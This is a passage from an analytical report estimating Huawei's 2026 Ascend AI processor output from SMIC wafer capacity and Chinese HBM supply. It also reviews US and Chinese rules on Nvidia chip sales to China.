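Epoch AI's estimate would require almost twice as many dies as that plan. Its analysts derive the 1.5 million from memory supply and treat it as an upper limit because logic dies or packaging could run short first. They did not test whether SMIC could supply 3 million dies. The move to smaller dies may explain the gap. At the defect rate implied by a 40% yield on the 910C's die, a wafer gives 32 good dies for the 910C and 82 for the 950. SMIC could then make about two and a half times as many good dies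 from the same wafers, provided that N+3 has no more defects than N+2.

The 5 million from Patel and colleagues is a hypothetical maximum, since they expected a memory shortage to keep actual output far lower. They also wrote in their study that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but only 1.6 million 910C dies fit on that many wafers even if none is faulty. At a 40% yield, SMIC would make 640,000 working dies a month, or 7.7 million a year, so they probably meant millions per year.

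Estimates can vary widely because differences between assumptions multiply. If SMIC starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month, gives 10% of them to the Ascend 950 and has a yield of 20%, Huawei would get about 270,000 processors a year. With 45,000 wafers a month, a 40% share and a 60% yield, it would get 7.4 million. Of the 27-fold difference, the share accounts for a factor of four, yield for three and capacity for 2.25. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would increase output by only an eighth.

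The share of wafers used for Ascend is the hardest of these figures to estimate from outside, because Huawei and SMIC can change it without building anything. Teardowns show the size of the dies, and equipment imports give some idea of capacity, but neither shows how many wafers carry Ascend dies. The calculation therefore cannot confirm that Huawei will make 750,000 950PRs, but the target looks feasible. Even the low capacity estimate would be enough at a 40% yield if Ascend received a little over a quarter of the wafers.

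### The increase expected in 2027

An investor's remark in December 2026 suggests that Huawei was behind that target. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* quotes Zhao Xi, an investment director at a Shanghai asset manager, on market expectations that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend 950s and 960s would rise from tens of thousands a month to more than 100,000, and perhaps to several hundred thousand. If capacity was still tens of thousands a month in December, Huawei could not have been shipping the 125,000 950PRs a month needed to meet the target at an even pace from July. At 90,000 a month, for example, it would have shipped 540,000 in six months. But Zhao was describing market talk during a rally in which suppliers' shares rose by up to 20% in a day, and such talk can be out of date or wrong.

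SMIC probably has enough wafers for the lower of the expected increases. At a 40% yield, making 100,000 Ascend 950s a month takes about 4,400 wafers, and making 300,000 takes about 13,100. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC will have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. SMIC has stockpiled foreign equipment for the expansion, and they note that some of its factories may still receive deep-ultraviolet scanners good enough for 7-nanometre chips.

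The Ascend 960 will need more of SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make it on N+3 too, so Huawei must get most of the extra speed from larger dies or more of them. If each 960 has twice as much silicon as a 950, making 300,000 a month would take more than 26,000 wafers, a third of the projected capacity. Larger dies would also have a lower yield, so SMIC would need even more wafers. For Huawei to receive that many processors in January 2027, SMIC would have had to start the wafers in May 2026.

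## Estimates of the high-bandwidth memory available to Huawei

To make an Ascend processor, a packaging plant must mount memory beside SMIC's compute dies. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest near-term limit on Huawei's production. Huawei has three sources: foreign HBM bought before the US controls of December 2024, smuggled HBM, and a small Chinese supply. It also designed the 950PR around a slower memory that is easier to get.

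### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with metal to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the wires are exposed, adds tiny metal bumps to both sides and cuts out the dies. It stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die that connects to the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) counts more than 1,000 wires between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue today.

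The vias take up a lot of space. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory. An HBM wafer therefore holds little more than half as much memory as a DDR4 wafer, even if every die works. The vias also have to carry enough power to the top of the stack, and heat has to escape from the middle.

Stacking causes further losses. If each bond succeeds with probability p, a stack of n dies on a base works with probability p^n. At 99% per bond, 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks work. At 95%, the figures are 66% and 54%. Patel, Xie and Bennett add that small misalignments build up from layer to layer, so real yields fall faster than this in tall stacks.

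### The stock from before the controls

The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) values those 7 million Samsung stacks at more than $1 billion, or roughly $150 each.

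A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million processors if every package worked. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages work. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs (four stacks each) and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. The number of 910Cs that Huawei could still build is

(13 million × h × y − 6.08 million) / 8

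where h is Huawei's share of the stacks and y the packaging yield. With both at 0.8, the result is 280,000. It is very sensitive to these two guesses. If either falls to 0.7 the result is 150,000, and if either rises to 0.9 it is 410,000.

### The grey market

The 2024 controls covered loose HBM stacks but not memory already attached to a chip. Grunewald and Akula describe how Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Patel and colleagues named two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. By September 2025 they believed this route had closed, since the two companies' revenue had returned to normal.

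*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) says that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 by other routes in June 2026, partly through foreign offices and partner firms in third countries. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information about decoy processors and shipments through Hong Kong. A Shenzhen broker quoted a price of about $4,000, and Huawei had told some clients to find their own HBM.

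If the broker meant $4,000 for one stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, or 43% of the card's September price. That share is believable, since Grunewald and Akula estimate that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. Huawei would presumably charge less for a card if the customer supplied the memory, so it could ship as many cards as planned but collect less revenue.

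Epoch AI estimates how much HBM is smuggled from the monthly accounts of CoAsia and Faraday. It treats unusually high revenue as HBM sales, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. It estimates that smuggling in 2025 left enough of the old stock for another 150,000 910Cs, which raises the 2026 figure from 280,000 to 430,000, and that smuggling in 2026 adds enough memory for 80,000 950DTs.

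Epoch AI calls these numbers highly speculative, and the assumed price of $15 per gigabyte may be too low. Reuters' sources said in September that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would cover enough memory for only 27,000 950DTs. However, brokers further down the supply chain may add most of the markup, in which case $15 could be about right.

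### CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker, with 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Wang and colleagues estimated that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and expected it to use about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. They assumed that 35% of its HBM3 dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%.

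CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry with HBM. It gets more than three times as many bits per wafer from ordinary DRAM, and at higher margins. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* reports that CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 with a gross margin of 85%. Wang and colleagues note that the prospectus for CXMT's July share listing did not mention HBM, though they expect the government to push the company to make more of it.

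Progress in 2026 was slower than CXMT had planned. Early in the year, Tom's Hardware reported that the company would mass-produce HBM3 that year and had sent samples to chip developers, including Huawei. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing CXMT's HBM3E.

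On 28 October two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests the memory performed more like the older HBM3. One of the two people expected limited production to begin within two months, so the output reported in the summer was probably samples. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

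### Who makes HiBL and HiZQ

Huawei designed its own memory for the Ascend 950, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but has not disclosed who manufactures it. If HiBL is a form of phone memory, as it probably is, CXMT could supply it from its ordinary production. HiZQ is harder to supply because it has to be real HBM.

One candidate is XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that Patel, Xie and Bennett describe as a Huawei affiliate. In August 2025, XMC was making HBM wafers for Huawei and SJSemi was packaging them, but only on a research scale. Another candidate is SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims that Huawei and SwaySure are building DRAM factories together, which Huawei denies.

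CXMT is the most likely source of large quantities of HBM. The 950DT gets 4 TB/s from four stacks, or 1 TB/s each, while a standard HBM3 stack delivers about 0.8 TB/s. CXMT's memory would therefore be too slow with a standard interface but could reach 1 TB/s with more data lines, so Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom interface. In late November, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported a Huawei design with twice the data-pin density of HBM now in mass production. It is unclear whether that design is HiZQ 2.0 or a successor.

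### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI matches each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The old Samsung stacks work in the 910C but are too slow and too small for the 950DT, which uses HBM from CXMT, XMC and smugglers.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of the Chinese supply on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures for CXMT, which it treats as year-end rates. It allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend, so only wafers started from August 2025 to July 2026 count towards 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's output. It also assumes that each 950DT carries 96 GB in four stacks. Huawei lists a 144 GB version too, but that needs twelve-layer stacks, which are harder for CXMT to make.

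The result is about 240,000 950DTs, and a rough calculation gives the same number. If CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month until December 2025 and then increased steadily towards 30,000, it started about 111,000 in the relevant twelve months. Huawei's share of these, together with XMC's output, is equivalent to 94,000 wafers. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a wafer has room for about 417 dies of 3 GB. At Wang and colleagues' yields, 102 of those dies end up in 12.8 working stacks. With four stacks per card and a packaging yield of 80%, each wafer supplies 2.55 cards, so 94,000 wafers supply about 240,000.

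The table changes one assumption at a time in this calculation.

| Assumption | 950DTs from Chinese HBM in 2026 |
|---|---|
| As above | 240,000 |
| Overall HBM yield of 20% | 200,000 |
| Huawei gets only half of CXMT's HBM | 170,000 |
| Every card has 144 GB | 160,000 |
| No delay between wafer and finished chip | 460,000 |

Huawei's share deserves particular doubt, because Alibaba owns nearly 4% of CXMT and its chip unit is testing the same memory.

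Epoch AI reaches its median of 1.5 million processors by adding the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory, the 430,000 910Cs and the 750,000 950PRs. Huawei's computing output is 6% of Nvidia's at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, compared with just under 4% at the median, so the upper end of the Huawei estimate can be at most about 1.6 times the median.

Epoch AI took half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, from press reports of Huawei's own plan rather than from a memory calculation, after judging that CXMT made enough suitable memory for hundreds of thousands of them. The total's close match with the 1.5 million that Huawei reportedly expected to ship is therefore weaker support for the estimate than it seems.

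### Other estimates of the Chinese supply

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips that year without more foreign HBM.

Grunewald and Akula's estimate, from February 2026, is much higher. They expected Chinese makers to produce about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for about 600,000 processors with eight stacks each and a packaging yield of 70%:

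7,000,000 / 8 × 0.7 = 612,500

The estimate uses the word "dies", but the calculation works only if this means stacks. Seven million single dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 processors.

The 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would require 1.2 million stacks, which implies about 1.55 million for China as a whole. Timing may explain most of the gap between that and 7 million. Epoch AI says its year-end rates and five-month delay together cut its estimate by three quarters, so without them it would be around 6 million. The autumn reports about CXMT make 7 million look far too high for 2026 and also cast doubt on 1.55 million.

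### Evidence from the shortage

The reports of rising card prices in September 2026 offer a check that does not depend on wafer counts. A shortage of compute dies could also have raised Ascend card prices, but it would not explain why Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM. They would be unlikely to pay that much unless they had dies they could not otherwise sell. CXMT's decision to start production when most of its HBM fails suggests the same thing, as do Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and the tools for making it, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

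The shortage supports Epoch AI's finding that memory is the scarcer part for chips that use HBM, but it cannot confirm the number of chips because Reuters' sources gave no quantities.

### How far the 950PR escapes the limit

The 950PR needs no conventional HBM if Epoch AI is right about its memory. The planned 750,000 cards require 120 million gigabytes of memory, at 128 GB per card and a packaging yield of 80%. Producing that much would take about 65,000 wafers, less than 2% of CXMT's annual wafer capacity, if the memory is as dense as SK Hynix's DDR4 and 70% of each wafer becomes usable memory.

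Huawei still has to pay the market price. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average DRAM prices rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in the three quarters to March 2026, more than quadrupling in nine months. This may help explain why the 950PR became more expensive even though it avoids the HBM shortage.

The two versions of the 950 share the same dies, so if HBM runs short, Huawei can put more of them into 950PRs, provided that customers accept slow output. The big internet companies ordered the 950PR even though Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

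Huawei seems to be continuing to make low-bandwidth chips. Epoch AI saw no sign of more of them in the roadmap to 2029, but the 960PR announced in September has 1.5 times the memory capacity and bandwidth of the 950PR. That would be consistent with using 50% more memory parts of the same kind.

### A combined estimate of output

Huawei can make each type of processor only until it runs out of memory or dies for it. For the 910C, memory runs out first. The 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 1.1 million good dies. Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies may have included 400,000 good ones, and SMIC could make the rest from fewer than 2,000 wafers a month.

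Memory also limits supply of the 950DT, and Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 cards now looks too high. In September, Huawei expected large-scale supply of the 950DT around the turn of the year, and in late October CXMT was only preparing limited production of HBM3E. A reasonable guess is 100,000 cards, which includes Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 with smuggled memory and a small number with Chinese-made memory. This could be too low if HiZQ has an undisclosed supplier.

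The supply of dies limits production of the 950PR. If SMIC made 20,000 advanced wafers a month and used a quarter of them for the 950 for six months, a 40% yield would give Huawei about 680,000 processors across both versions.

| Processor | Memory is enough for | Dies are enough for | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | at least 430,000 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | 100,000 | 680,000, shared with the 950PR | 100,000 |
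| 950PR | well over 750,000 | 580,000 after the 950DTs | 580,000 |
| Total | | | 1.1 million |

This estimate is about a quarter below Epoch AI's median, mainly because it uses the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity. With 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei could make all 750,000 planned 950PRs, and the total would be nearly 1.3 million. The lower figure fits better with Xu's remark in September that supply of the 950PR was "not very big".

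Huawei could reach its $12 billion forecast even under the lower estimate. If it sold all the 910Cs and 950PRs within the year, they would bring in $11.0 billion at early-2026 prices and $14.0 billion at September prices.

### Supply in 2027

CXMT's expansion should help Huawei more in 2027. Wang and colleagues expect it to process 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. If Huawei's share falls to 70%, as Epoch AI assumes, and the yield stays at 25%, the same calculation gives enough Chinese HBM for about 790,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs. But the 960DT, due in early 2027, carries 288 GB, so the same memory would be enough for only about 260,000 of them.

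A better yield would raise both numbers in proportion. Equipment could become a constraint. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has probably bought enough machines to make HBM only until 2026 or 2027.

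## The rules in Washington and Beijing on Nvidia chips

A Chinese company that wanted to import Nvidia's AI chips in 2026 needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments. The US government publishes its export rules, so anyone can check their wording and dates. Chinese officials have mostly given companies instructions in private, so news reports are the main source for what those instructions were.

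| Date | Government | Measure | Form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | US | H20 sales, with 15% of proceeds to the government | individual licences | H20 now falls under the January 2026 rule |
| August 2025 | China | companies discouraged from using the H20 | notices reported by Bloomberg | still reported in July 2026 |
| November 2025 | China | domestic chips only in new state-funded data centres | order reported by Reuters | presumably in force |
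| 8 December 2025 | US | H200 sales for a 25% fee | presidential announcement | carried out through the January rule |
| 15 January 2026 | US | case-by-case licences for the H200 | final rule | in force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| By May 2026 | China | Nvidia hardware for use abroad only | reported instruction | unclear |
| 31 May 2026 | US | licences for Chinese companies' units abroad | guidance on a 2023 requirement | in force |
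| By July 2026 | China | 80% domestic technology in a data-centre programme | reported plan | unclear |
| 19 November 2026 | US | limits on remote access, five more countries and foundries | interim final rule | in force |

### The US licence for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The regulations changed only five weeks later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed applications to export these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refused them. Since 15 January it has decided case by case, so an exporter has a real chance of getting a licence but is not guaranteed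 one.

A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever format gives the highest result. The H200 performs 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and its bandwidth is also within the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 54,000. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, would have a TPP of about 8,000, so the US TPP limit is about 2.6 times as high.

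The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Nvidia therefore cannot use it to sell a new model designed for China, as the H20 was. For chips that do qualify, the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received since it went on sale, measured in computing power.
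- The exports may not delay any US order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US users.
- The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user, or give such users remote access.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must screen its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China and seven other places.
- Companies that rent the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
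- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there before export.

If US customers had bought a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. That limit probably rises slowly, because US customers have mostly moved on to newer chips. The terms may also be unwelcome in Beijing, since the list of remote users would show Washington who a Chinese cloud company's customers are.

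The rule does not mention the 25% fee, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US raised tariffs at the same time on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States for laboratory testing before sending them to China. The tariff is therefore probably how the US collects the fee. It also avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

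In a BIS statement justifying the sales, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. If Chinese companies keep using Nvidia's chips, their engineers will keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

### What Chinese officials told companies

Beijing's resistance began in the summer of 2025, when officials questioned Nvidia about the H20 and discouraged companies from using it. Almost a year later, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) still described the H20 as a chip Beijing had urged technology companies not to use.

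The H200 met similar resistance. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published as BIS posted its rule, noted that Trump's adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip. The same week, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. At the end of January, its sources said Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by several companies, including DeepSeek, but had not settled the conditions. By May, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese technology companies had been told to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

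Chinese regulators publicly cited security when they questioned Nvidia about the H20. Gao also refers to Beijing's ambition to replace American technology. Hidden weaknesses in the chips would matter most in government systems, so the security explanation fits the 2025 notices, which were strongest for government work. An instruction that keeps Nvidia hardware out of private companies' data centres in China but allows it abroad fits industrial policy better, because it reserves the home market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

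Outsiders have not seen the instructions, but Beijing almost certainly discouraged purchases of the H20, since several outlets reported this over a long period and the regulator's questions were public. The instruction on overseas use is less certain because Tom's Hardware gives no source for it. It is consistent with the fact that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s by May, despite having US licences and Chinese orders.

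The exact strength of such guidance is harder to establish, because officials may press some companies more than others or change their minds without announcing it. In November 2025, for example, regulators reportedly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Yet the following summer the company received about 10,000 H200s, according to unnamed sources cited in iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Regulators may have made an exception or dropped the ban, or ByteDance may have installed the chips in an older data centre.

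### The deadlock

Tom's Hardware attributed the lack of H200 deliveries to a stalemate at customs. It reported that US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing steered Nvidia hardware abroad. The January rule largely confirms the US half of this account. It allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries, re-exports to China from third countries, and transfers within China.

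| Where the chip runs | US rules after January 2026 | Beijing's reported position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in China | licence possible for the H200 and weaker chips | discouraged |
| A Chinese company's own data centre abroad | BIS normally refuses a licence | allowed |
| A foreign company's data centre abroad that rents chips to Chinese customers | no specific limit on renting until November | allowed |

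A Chinese company that wanted to use Nvidia chips could therefore satisfy both governments only by renting them abroad. Renting also gave it access to stronger chips than the H200, because data centres in countries such as Malaysia could buy Nvidia's latest chips.

The second row was in some doubt until the end of May. The US had required licences for Chinese companies' foreign units since November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement for the strongest chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that system's new requirements. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance created no new restriction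 and, until further notice, let legitimate data-centre operators keep using chips they already had. But it made clear that Chinese companies would need a licence to follow Beijing's instruction by buying H200s for their own sites in Southeast Asia.

*The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reported that the US had meanwhile approved more buyers, clearing H200 sales in May to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and the computer maker Lenovo. The deals then reportedly waited for clearance from Beijing. This evidence is weak because the article appears to be AI-generated and names no source for the approvals. Individual export licences are generally confidential, so the published rule shows who may apply but not who received a licence.

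According to iFeng, each Chinese company could buy up to 100,000 H200s. If all ten companies had bought the maximum, their million chips would have had slightly more peak computing power than the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026. That gave Beijing a strong reason to let H200s in slowly if it wanted to protect demand for domestic chips.

### From no deliveries to $2.4 billion, and back to none

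Nvidia probably made its first H200 deliveries to China between mid-May and mid-July. In May, Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia had not shipped any H200s there. In mid-July, Kessler said that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). The small sales in China that Nvidia reported in August are consistent with the May report, because they cover a quarter that ran from late April to 26 July and would include chips delivered in June or July. The February date in Nvidia's filing is for the US permission, not the first delivery.

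iFeng's sources said that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, those 20,000 chips would bring in $600 million, or 0.7% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which is consistent with Nvidia's figure of less than 1%. The deliveries are the best evidence that Beijing approved some purchases, since chips that Nvidia shipped openly would have needed to clear Chinese customs.

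Sales then grew quickly. In the quarter to late October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was only 2.2% of Nvidia's announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, but not far below the $3 billion a quarter that Huawei's forecast implies for Ascend. At $30,000 a chip, the sales would amount to 80,000 chips.

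On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia left those sales out of its forecast. The halt cast doubt on what AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) calls a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing.

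Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". His remark suggests that Nvidia stopped sales because of politics rather than a lack of customers, though it does not show which government was responsible. The January rule remained in effect, so Nvidia could resume sales without a new regulation if both governments were willing.

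### Domestic technology in Chinese data centres

China combines its restrictions on Nvidia with requirements to buy Chinese products. In a Bloomberg article, Gao describes a government-led plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. The plan is larger than the November 2025 order for state-funded data centres and, unlike that order, would leave some room for foreign suppliers. Its stated aim is to spread the use of AI in areas from healthcare to city management.

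The 80% could mean several things. If it refers to value, a data centre could spend a fifth of its budget on a few expensive Nvidia processors. The same purchase might break the limit if the figure refers to computing power, because each Nvidia chip is more powerful. "Core technologies" may also include memory, network equipment and software, so a high domestic share of those could offset foreign processors. Tom's Hardware describes a looser target, with domestic vendors under pressure to cover "up to" 80% of demand.

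The potential market is large on any of these readings. Spread evenly, the plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year. If half of that went on AI chips and Chinese companies supplied 80% of them by value, those companies would receive 160 billion yuan a year, or about $24 billion. That is twice Huawei's forecast for 2026, although Huawei would share it with its domestic rivals. The plan had only been reported as of July 2026, so it is more relevant to demand in later years than to the 2026 forecast.

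### The US rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted the renting of advanced chips. As an interim final rule, it took legal effect on publication, 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may then revise it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen this happen before.

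The rule's main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 220 B300s reach it, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

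The rule requires a licence, which BIS will grant or refuse case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Renting chips for commercial recommendation systems is exempt because BIS sees less danger in them. ByteDance could therefore keep using rented Nvidia chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but could train a large language model on the same scale only with chips rented from a licensed supplier.

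Two other provisions restrict the supply of chips:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.
- Foundries and packaging plants already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI processor unless they could show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in, or belongs to a company from, a country that needs a licence.

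The foundry provision has little direct effect on Huawei, which had already lost legal access to TSMC, but makes it harder for other firms to order TSMC dies on Huawei's behalf. Chinese chip designers that still use foreign foundries are more exposed, and some may turn to SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for wafers.

BIS cited national security, saying that rented computing power could help train AI for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That reasoning can be reconciled with the January argument that sales to China would strengthen US industry if Washington's aim is to keep Chinese companies on older American hardware. The January rule allows nothing stronger than the H200, requires the exporter to identify remote users and limits the total, while a Chinese company renting abroad could use Nvidia's best chips without any of those conditions. Nvidia announced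 its halt two days before the new rule took effect, so Chinese companies lost the licensed purchases and much of the rental option at almost the same time.

Lawyers may contest parts of the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable". Enforcement will depend on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers, because the requirement applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use.

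Chinese developers responded by planning to adopt domestic chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited by Yicai Global. Those plans can add little to Huawei's 2026 revenue, because Ascend chips made from wafers that SMIC began processing in November will probably not be finished until mid-2027.

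## What Chinese buyers chose when Nvidia chips were on offer

A purchase shows what a buyer prefers only if the alternatives were in stock and the buyer was free to choose them. Since 2025, governments or shortages have usually kept Chinese technology companies from buying at least one of the alternatives. Four episodes are still informative, especially when compared.

| Date | Chip on offer | Price per card | Response of the big private companies | Main alternatives | Pressure from Beijing |
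|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Huawei Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan | tests, but few large orders | Nvidia's H20, when available | to buy domestic chips |
| September 2025 | Nvidia RTX 6000D | about 50,000 yuan | little interest | a cheaper grey-market Nvidia card; hopes for the H20 and B30A | to cancel orders |
| From December 2025 | Nvidia H200 | not reported | requests for more than 400,000 | no comparable Chinese chip | purchases needed approval |
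| October 2026 | Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 | $11,400, or 76,500 yuan | orders for more than 3 million | the Ascend 950PR, scarce and over 80,000 yuan | general limits on imports |

### Reluctance to buy the Ascend 910C

In 2025 The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were testing Huawei's chips but had not ordered many. Its sources were employees of these companies and of smaller technology firms. They said the big companies preferred to keep using Nvidia chips, even though US restrictions were making those chips scarcer.

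Huawei's 910C had better specifications than Nvidia's H20 in most respects. It is about five times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, though it has only 80% of the H20's memory bandwidth. A company that still preferred the H20 must have cared more about software, reliability or the 8-bit floating-point format FP8, which the 910C does not support. Three people in engineering operations at Chinese technology firms said Nvidia's chips performed better than domestic ones, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025).

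The companies also bought H20s against official advice. Chinese authorities summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain their purchases but did not order them to stop. The companies were willing to risk displeasing the government, so they probably wanted the chips quite badly.

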